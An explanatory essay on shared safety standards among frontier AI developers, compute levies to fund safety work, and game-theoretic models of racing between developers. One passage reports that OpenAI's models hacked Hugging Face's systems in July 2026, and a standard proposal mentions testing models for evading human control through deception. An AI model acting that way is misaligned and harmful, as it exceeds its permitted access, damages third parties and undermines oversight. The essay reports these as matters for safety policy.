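# Shared safety standards among AI developers and the use of compute levies to support them

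## What shared safety standards and compute levies are

A shared safety standard is a stated set of tests, safeguards and checks that several competing AI developers meet, either by agreement or because a law requires it. A compute levy is a compulsory payment that rises with the computing power a developer buys or uses. The first idea comes from safety regulation and the second from public finance. Meeting a standard takes money and time, so a company that does it alone may fall behind rivals that do not. A levy could pay for safety work that every developer needs, and a discount for developers that meet the standard could make adopting it cheaper than refusing it.

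### The developers

Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, estimates how much computing capacity five of the largest were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same capacity.

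| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order at the top is uncertain. It is clearer that the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The Google and Meta laboratories belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips but use only some of them for frontier models. SpaceX runs its own data centres and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its AI rivals. The company that buys a chip is therefore often not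 the one that trains a model on it, which complicates any plan to charge "the developer" for compute.

### What a standard asks of them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a concrete safety standard. The proposal has no legal force, and its authors did not commit their employers to it. But they included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, so it gives some idea of what people inside rival companies thought a common standard should contain.

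Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The developer also tests how far people can control the model's behaviour.

The developer then chooses safeguards based on the results. It might release a low-risk model without restriction and withhold a very dangerous one. Many models would fall in between, and the developer might release these only after further training to make them more likely to avoid risky instructions.

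Outside experts also examine the model, which Anderljung and colleagues expected to make the assessment more rigorous and the developer more accountable to the public. After release, when people find ways to get more out of the model than its developer did, the developer has to repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that nobody had settled what counts as "sufficiently dangerous", and that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Two companies could run different tests, set different thresholds, and both claim to meet the standard. A workable standard needs agreed tests and thresholds, which are the parts companies have most to argue about.

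The outside check is also hard to get right. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted a lot of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. METR was studying the pace of research, not compliance with a standard, but an inspector of safeguards would also need access to commercial secrets, and the public would have to trust the inspector's conclusions. Anthropic had already announced plans for a more permanent arrangement that September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI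 development inside frontier labs* describes embedding evaluators from several organisations, who would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, verify safety practices and report incidents.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power that companies need to train AI models and run them for customers. It was Anthropic's biggest expense in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

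*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three uses of a frontier developer's compute. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. All three use the same chips, so chip time spent on safety research is unavailable for capability research or serving customers.

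The effect of adding safety compute depends on where a developer takes it from. If it comes from customers, capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share for now but wait longer for better models. Gan, an economist, roughly estimates this delay in a simulated scenario in which very capable AI arrives over 18 months. Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research postpones the end of that period by about 0.11 months, or some three days. The figure depends on assumptions about how research responds to compute, and Gan also assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

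The best evidence of how an AI developer actually split its compute spending in 2026 is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went to serving paying customers, down from as much as 44 percent a year earlier. Perhaps another $640 million went to free access to its Claude models. The remainder, at least $5.93 billion or about 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

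The accounts do not separate safety research from capability research, but Anthropic gave partial figures in September, which Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. If that week was typical, and if research took about two thirds of all compute, as it did in the first half, safety research used roughly 4 percent of the total.

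That number is a rough estimate. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called the figure conservative. A rival could count the same work as safety research and report a higher share without changing what its researchers do. Gan adds that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and that Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and does not assess it workload by workload. Any rule that treats the three uses differently, such as a charge that exempts safety research, would need better accounting.

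One company's compute split is also a poor guide to another's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so even its own earlier split may not hold.

### Accidents that harm rivals and tests that help them

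Two ideas from economics explain why companies might spend too little on safety even when their managers care about it.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The cost to Hugging Face was an externality, because Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions. The part of the cost that OpenAI bore itself was not, such as pausing some of its training after finding out, which Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

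Other developers may also have suffered from a loss of public trust in the whole industry, though it is hard to tell how much. Ghaffary describes rising alarm about AI that September and calls from company heads for slower development, but attributes much of the alarm to the public resignation of an Anthropic employee.

Suppose a serious accident at one developer leads a government to halt sales of every frontier model for a month, and five developers of equal size each lose a month's revenue. The company that had the accident bears only a fifth of the loss. A precaution that would spare the industry $100 million in expected losses therefore saves the company that pays for it only $20 million. If the precaution costs $30 million, a company that considers only its own finances will skip it, even though the industry as a whole would gain a net $70 million.

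The second idea is the public good, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* by two properties: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can shut others out. A low risk of world war has both properties. Fish in the open ocean have only the second, since anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. An academic journal has only the first, since any number of people can read it but the publisher can limit access to subscribers.

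A published safety test is a public good in this sense because any developer can run it without using it up. Something close to this already exists for measuring how far AI has taken over AI research. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic applied a rating scale developed by Epoch AI and believes that any frontier developer could reproduce the method with its own data and have a third party validate the result. A test that a company keeps to itself is more like the journal, because the company can keep others out even though sharing the test would cost it little.

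An accident caused by one company's carelessness can harm everyone. Safety work has a related problem, because everyone gains from a published test that only one company paid for. Suppose a good test costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. It is worth building, since the total benefit is $20 million, but no single developer will build it because each does better by waiting for another to pay. Economists call this free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues expect AI safety to suffer from it, because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit.

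There are exceptions. If the test were worth $12 million to the largest developer, that developer would build it alone and the others would use it for free. Some safety results are also risky to publish. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work can advance capability, so sharing it can spread capability gains too. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly on the ground that full disclosure might have shown rivals how to go faster. Public safety work is therefore narrower than safety research as a whole. It includes only research, tests and tools whose results any developer or government can use.

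### The levy and its three purposes

A government charges a compute levy on some quantity, called the base, such as chips bought or hours of chip time used. A levy of 1 percent on compute spending would have come to about $90 million for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and would come to $500 million on the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for the full year. Both figures hold only if the companies change nothing in response.

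Someone designing a levy might want it for any of three reasons, and they pull against one another.

A compute levy can address free-riding by raising money for public safety work that no single developer would fund. The best levy for this purpose has a low rate and a base that is difficult to avoid, so it brings in a predictable sum and barely changes companies' plans.

A levy can also be used to slow the use of compute. It must then be high enough that developers use fewer chips or chip-hours, and the more it reduces use, the less revenue each percentage point of tax raises. The argument for such a levy is that if building more capable models puts risks on others, the developer should pay for that externality. But compute is a rough proxy for risk. A uniform levy charges careful and careless developers at the same rate, and it makes safety research and customer service more expensive along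 with capability research.

A levy can reward adoption of a safety standard by giving a credit to developers that meet it. If the credit halved the 1 percent levy, OpenAI would save $250 million a year by qualifying, based on its 2026 commitment. If the credit worked perfectly, every developer would meet the standard, and the levy would provide half as much money for public safety work.

A government can pursue more than one of these aims, but it then has to say which takes priority when they conflict. For example, a levy that raises less than expected fails at the first aim but may succeed at the other two.

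### How it differs from a tax on AI

The phrase "compute tax" already has a wider meaning in public debate. Business Report, summarising an article in The Wall Street Journal, describes a tax on the computing power behind AI that supporters hope will offset job losses, slow automation and raise public revenue. Critics say it could stifle innovation or raise costs for businesses that use AI. Supporters disagree about whether the aim is to redistribute wealth, slow automation or fund social services.

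A tax meant to replace lost wages or share out the profits of AI could look identical to a safety levy on a company's bill, since both might charge a set amount per chip. But the tax responds to a change in who earns what, which would come even if every model were perfectly safe. Its rate would naturally depend on how many jobs disappear or how large the profits are, and its revenue goes to workers or the general budget. The safety levy responds to risk and to the shortage of shared safety work. Its revenue pays for that work, and its rate may depend on whether the payer meets a standard. Someone who doubts that AI will destroy many jobs can therefore still favour a safety levy, and someone who wants AI profits shared may see no reason to spend the money on testing models.

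As of November 2026, no government appears to charge a compute levy whose revenue is legally reserved for AI safety, though the evidence is indirect and would not rule out a small charge somewhere. Business Report treats even a general compute tax as an idea under debate. A levy to fund safety has received even less attention. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do much of the computing for AI, should fund safety research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets aside no compute for safety research.

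## Finding out why developers do not adopt the same standard

Suppose no frontier developer adopts a safety standard, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did. This coordination failure can have two quite different causes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by staying out of the standard even when all the others adopt it. In an assurance game, each would adopt it if it were sure that the others would. Nobody adopts in either case, but the remedies differ. Developers in an assurance game need confidence in one another, and a pledge that takes effect once everyone has signed may be enough. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would have a reason to break that pledge after signing it, so the remedy has to change what each of them gains or loses by complying.

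### An example with four developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Four identical developers each spend $10 billion a year on compute. Meeting the standard costs a developer $200 million a year and brings it benefits worth $250 million, for instance through fewer accidents of its own. Each rival that adopts the standard brings the developer another $100 million in benefits, because a rival's accident can hurt it. The developer gets these benefits from rivals whether or not it adopts the standard itself, so they do not affect its decision.

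Adopting the standard also weakens a developer's competitive position. A developer that adopts alone loses $600 million to rivals that release models sooner. The loss falls by $200 million for each rival that has adopted, reaching zero when all three have, because buyers and insurers come to expect the standard.

The developer's gain from adopting is therefore its own benefit minus both the $200 million cost of compliance and whatever remains of the $600 million. The last column shows the same calculation for a standard that brings the adopter a benefit of only $100 million.

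| Rivals that have adopted | Gain from adopting, own benefit $250m | Gain from adopting, own benefit $100m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$550m | –$700m |
| 1 | –$350m | –$500m |
| 2 | –$150m | –$300m |
| 3 | +$50m | –$100m |
| Gain to each if all four move together | +$350m | +$200m |

If each developer's own benefit is $250 million, the developers are in an assurance game. None wants to be among the first three to adopt, but the fourth gains $50 million by joining, and once all four have adopted, none wants to leave. If the own benefit is $100 million, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would still gain $200 million if all four adopted, but each would be $100 million better off if only the other three did.

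The difference is whether the standard pays for itself once every other developer has adopted it. Here it does if the developer's own benefit exceeds the $200 million cost. If the benefit exceeded $800 million, a developer would adopt the standard even if no other developer did.

Developers in an assurance game can still find it hard to move to a shared standard. Suppose a developer expects its three rivals either all to adopt or all to stay out. Adopting gains it $50 million if they adopt and loses it $550 million if they don't, so it should adopt only if it thinks the chance that they will is at least about 92 percent. Search friction, the cost and delay of finding partners with compatible terms, is a separate problem that may also stall willing developers.

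One reluctant developer can keep the others from adopting a shared standard. Suppose three of the four developers get $250 million from the standard and the fourth gets $100 million. The fourth won't adopt it whatever the others do. Each of the other three can then count on at most two rivals adopting, and would lose $150 million by joining them, so none of the three adopts either. All four forgo a combined $1.25 billion a year because the fourth is $100 million short. A payment or levy credit slightly above that amount would persuade it to adopt.

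Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that secretly stopped meeting the standard would gain $100 million a year until the others found out. If they then abandoned the standard too, it would lose the $200 million a year it had been getting from the arrangement. If the standard matters for only 18 months, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than a year, so fast and reliable checks could be enough to sustain the agreement.

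### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions that together produce a many-player prisoner's dilemma: there are several independent actors; each has two options, one of which harms the others; each does better by choosing the harmful option; all would do better if nobody chose it; and agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan finds all five in AI development. He also doubts that repeated interaction will help, because it sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game has no end and everyone can see what everyone else does.

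The list is a useful starting point, but the paper is a preliminary draft by a single author, and the third condition is what separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Assuming that this condition holds means deciding in advance which of the two games developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the condition. The case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the form of a prisoner's dilemma only under certain assumptions about what each side gains. If racing raises the risk of disaster and also makes opponents more likely to race, it may not be in anyone's interest, even without an agreement.

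Formal models help here because they make the assumptions about gains and losses explicit. Most study how fast developers go, and few study safety standards directly. But a standard that takes time to meet slows a developer down, so the same incentives apply.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

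The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is the same tiny amount divided by *n*. The two balance when

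*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With four teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one quarter, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The chance falls to 50 percent if there are only two teams, or if the enmity among the four is halved. If skill mattered four times as much compared with cutting corners (μ = 4), the teams would choose full safety without any agreement.

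When the risk is above zero, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If all four teams cut safety, each still has a one-in-four chance of winning, but disaster is much more likely. Yet any one team would gain by choosing slightly less than full safety if the other three chose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. In the four-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 80 percent if the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 80 percent if they learn everyone's. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and it would not be prompted to do so if the rival's capabilities were hidden.

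The teams in this model, though, choose only once and cannot react to one another, and the only prize goes to the team that builds the first AI. Real frontier developers release one AI system after another and can change course when a rival does.

### Firms that can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for such responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster would end their profits for good. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

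The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Their choice depends on the size of the risk.

- **Low risk:** both firms race. They earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants an agreement in the first place.
- **Intermediate risk:** racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm will pace if the other does and race if the other does, which makes this an assurance game.
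- **High risk:** racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never slows down. Pacing is still stable.

The intermediate range of disaster rates runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If disaster risk rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, the rate to use is the constant one that would make racing equally valuable.

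In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the range runs from 0.5 to 1 and the disaster rate is 0.9. The formulas give each firm 0.40 per unit of its starting profit if both pace from a tie, and about 0.345 if both race. A firm that is slightly ahead gets about 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leading firm would much prefer that both pace, but it races if it expects its rival to race.

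Firms count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so a risk too small to trouble them could still be unacceptable to everyone else. In that case, they would oppose a common standard even if it bound every rival, which means the obstacle is not a failure to coordinate. Only a government acting for outsiders could justify imposing the standard.

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, but a developer can work on a stronger model for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even if the rival responds as soon as it finds out. When risk is intermediate and there is a ceiling on how dangerous the technology can become, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below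 a certain length. If the delay is longer, a firm does better by racing even when it expects its rival to pace, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

This is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, as Anthropic has said it will do by embedding evaluators, because they shorten the time in which a rival can cheat unseen. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger does not really contradict this. The teams in their model learn how close the race is but cannot respond to what a rival does, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model use the information to show restraint when a rival does.

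Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot resume racing once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. Firms that trust each other very little race until disaster, while two rational firms that trust each other a great deal rarely race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm loses less by waiting until it has seen the other stop. A developer could put off adopting a standard for the same reason.

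Public safety work also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Faster safety progress lets the firms pace under more conditions and makes racing stable under fewer, but it does not always eliminate racing. When risk rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Other models differ on whether a shared danger restrains developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not. If a catastrophe would hurt a developer equally whoever caused it, the danger does not affect the choice between going first and letting a rival go first, so the fear of losing the lead decides it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models rival states and suggests that adding shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.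 The outcome depends largely on whether one side's restraint leads the other to hold back, because restraint adds very little safety if the rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

### How much of the race is about winning

None of these models estimates how large the incentives are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, tries to estimate this. It models three developers during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

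The developers go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, they compete for leadership, and a developer that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at any developer would destroy the prospects of all three, but each counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the industry's cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, before a developer accepts the delay. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 from ignoring the others' losses, and 0.075 from the contest. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because nobody gets ahead and all losses count.

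| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, so the 69 months are better read as a benchmark than a proposal. A government might more plausibly consider the rule that allows at most a year's delay, but that rule achieves much less.

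The evidence does not support blaming the race only on the contest between developers or only on their failure to count all the harm that their own research adds. The two strengthen each other, so the share of the improvement that comes from removing the contest depends on which is removed first. In the table, removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement, since a common rule cuts it to 6 percent. If each developer first has to count all the harm while the contest continues, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent when Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75.

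The risk also rises with the number of developers, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five. Here Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous.

Restraint by one developer alone does fairly little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan's race is a prisoner's dilemma in which developers fix their research shares once, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. The ability to punish is what makes cooperation possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

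In the result most relevant to a safety standard, requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research instead of 5 percent, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. That is a large improvement, but developers would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, because safer technology makes speed less dangerous to them. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

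These two shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. No real company would do that, but the developers in the model give up revenue from customers because it is not counted. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is probably too large.

The other figures need similar care. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of developers are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes developers spend 50 percent on research, so the model assumes that they race rather than predicting it.

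For some inputs, no such value exists. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent is not the developers' best choice at any strength of contest. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the shared hazard alone then push them past 50 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He argues, reasonably, that the risk in an all-out race should be higher than these general estimates. But a reader who accepts the researchers' figures for the race itself cannot use his split between the two forces.

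### Signs of each obstacle

Either diagnosis could be right under the models, so someone designing a scheme has to look at how developers behave to tell which is. The signs below follow from the definitions and the four-developer example.

| What to look for | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The last developer outside a standard that all others meet | Joins | Stays out |
| Demands in negotiations | Proof that rivals will start on the same date | Penalties for anyone who breaks the agreement |
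| Compliance where nobody can check | Holds | Slips |
| Convincing news that rivals have adopted | Others follow | Others keep to their plans |
| Accounts that assume everyone has adopted | Own benefit exceeds own cost | Own cost exceeds own benefit |

Developers' financial accounts are probably the best place to start, because a regulator can examine them before anyone has adopted the standard. The regulator could ask developers for the cost of compliance, the sales they expect to lose, and the terms that insurers and large customers would offer if every developer adopted the standard. Developers have a reason to exaggerate the costs, so contracts and insurance quotes are better evidence than internal forecasts.

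Another test is whether developers would support a law that bound all of them. In both games they should, because each gains when everyone adopts the standard. If they oppose a well-drafted law that covers all their rivals, they may be in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, where the companies do not gain from the standard at all.

Public statements are weaker evidence. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer this, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. They may be right, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone paused than nobody did. Stronger evidence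 would show whether each company would still pause if its rivals had paused and nobody could check whether it had.

Reciprocity can also mislead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired several hundred people to play a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to a player's private risk of a setback if they won or tied.

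Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was less consistent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with the same game, points out that unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the opponent does. People may therefore copy a rival, as they would in an assurance game, even when the immediate payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment is limited as evidence about companies because the players were individuals and the analysis of how they responded to each other was exploratory. The researchers did that analysis after finding no support for their two preregistered hypotheses.

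If a developer adopts a standard after its rivals do, that is therefore some evidence of an assurance game. It is stronger evidence if the developer keeps following the standard when it could stop unnoticed. The reasons for not adopting a standard probably also differ between companies. A developer with a comfortable lead and cautious business customers may need only reassurance that its rivals will comply, while one that is behind may need an incentive to comply even if they do.

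### Can rivalry reward safety?

An opposing view is that competition itself pushes developers towards safety. Customers may avoid a model that leaks their data or sabotages their work. Courts may make a careless developer pay for the damage, and a serious accident may ruin its reputation. If these incentives are strong enough, a developer will adopt the standard alone, and rivals will have to follow to keep their customers. In the four-developer example, this would happen if the standard brought its first adopter more than $800 million.

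The models above cannot refute this view, because they mostly leave out the rewards. In Gan's race, customer revenue does not affect the developers' choices, and he accepts that including it could change how fast they go. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also had to bear some of society's losses. Liability does this, at least for accidents small enough that the company can pay.

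*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that safety may bring some profit if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but that fierce competition can distort the calculation. It does not settle which effect is larger, and there is little direct evidence either way. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment gives some reason to doubt that private penalties deter unsafe development, since raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose it.

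Customers and insurers also need to know which developers are safe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single reader, and it covered research papers rather than products. But if independent checks are equally rare for products, a careful developer will have trouble proving that it is safe. Navaie proposes a common code for such evidence but expects adoption to be difficult there too, because whoever adopts the code first is at a disadvantage.

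Markets are likely to reward developers most for preventing failures that customers notice and can trace to one company. The reward is weaker for preventing a rare catastrophe that would hit every developer and most of the public, because no customer can avoid it by switching to a safer supplier. Competition could therefore spread the everyday parts of a standard, such as protection against data leaks, while developers still face a prisoner's dilemma over costly tests for catastrophic risks. A designer who asks the diagnostic questions about each part of the standard separately may find that only some parts need a subsidy or a penalty.

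## Lowering the cost of finding partners and agreeing terms

Developers that would all gain from a shared standard and trust one another to adopt it still have to agree on what it requires and how to check compliance. This takes money and time, and if it takes too much of either, they may never write a standard they all want.

### Diamond's island

The economist Peter Diamond set out the classic model of search friction in "Aggregate Demand Management in Search Equilibrium" (1982). In his model, people on an island climb palm trees to pick coconuts. A taboo forbids them to eat coconuts they picked themselves, so each has to find someone else with a coconut and swap. The trees vary in height, and a person climbs one only if the prospect of a trade is worth the effort.

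Let *e* be the share of islanders carrying a coconut and *b*(*e*) the rate at which each of them finds a partner, which rises with *e*. People without a coconut come across trees at rate *a*, and a fraction *G* of those trees are low enough to be worth climbing. The economy is steady when people pick coconuts as fast as they trade them away:

*a* × (1 − *e*) × *G* = *e* × *b*(*e*)

*G* depends on how easy people expect trading to be, so the equation can have more than one solution. If people expect few partners, they climb only the lowest trees, so few coconuts circulate and partners are in fact scarce. High expectations can sustain a busy economy in the same way.

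In a simpler version with invented numbers, someone else's coconut is worth 10 to an islander, and climbing a tree to pick one to trade takes effort equivalent to 6. The chance of finding a partner before the coconut spoils equals the share of people who climb. Climbing is therefore worthwhile if 80 percent climb, because a picked coconut is worth 8 on average, but not if only 20 percent do, because it is then worth 2. Each climber also improves everyone else's chances of trading but ignores that benefit when deciding whether to climb, so even the busy economy has less activity than would be best.

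### What carries over to half a dozen developers

Frontier developers do not need to search for one another. Six companies make only 15 possible pairs, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* describes direct talks among three of them, reportedly including work on an industry standards body. Developers therefore do not face the scarcity of partners that drives Diamond's model.

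The first two developers to agree on a test of, say, whether a model helps with biological weapons have to define a failure, get lawyers to clear the exchange, and work out how one can check the other's results. The next pair can copy much of this work. Because the first pair pays for all of it and doesn't consider what it saves the others, too few developers go first. This is a reason to spend public money on template contracts and test protocols rather than on introducing developers to each other.

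Four obstacles remain once the developers know each other. The first is finding terms that suit companies with different products. A company that runs its model on its own servers can easily meet a duty to update safeguards after release, but one that has let customers download its model will find this hard. The second is the risk of revealing secrets. To show that a threshold is realistic, a developer may have to tell a rival what an unreleased model can do, and the rival can then refuse to sign. The other two are legal risk and the work of checking that everyone complies.

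In the four-developer example, if the standard pays for itself once all four adopt it, each developer then gains $350 million a year. But if reaching and policing the agreement costs each of them $400 million a year, with one-off costs spread over the agreement's life, each would lose $50 million a year by agreeing. They would therefore not agree, even though the standard would be worth $1.4 billion a year to the four combined. Any annual cost above $350 million each would also prevent agreement.

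A developer that leaves the standard avoids the cost of future inspections but cannot recover what it spent on negotiation. The last developer to join gains only $50 million a year from membership. If inspections cost more than that, each developer would do better to leave while the others stay, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

A common body can lower negotiation costs by replacing each developer's several negotiations with one. In this example, a negotiation costs each side $120 million a year. If every pair of the four developers negotiates separately, each developer pays for three negotiations, or $360 million. This is more than the $350 million it gains, so the agreement fails. If each developer negotiates once with a common body at the same price, it keeps $230 million of its gain.

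A government could also pay part of the cost, but this would not reduce the total. At $400 million each, the government would have to contribute just over $200 million a year in total, which makes sense only if the standard is worth at least that much to people outside the four companies.

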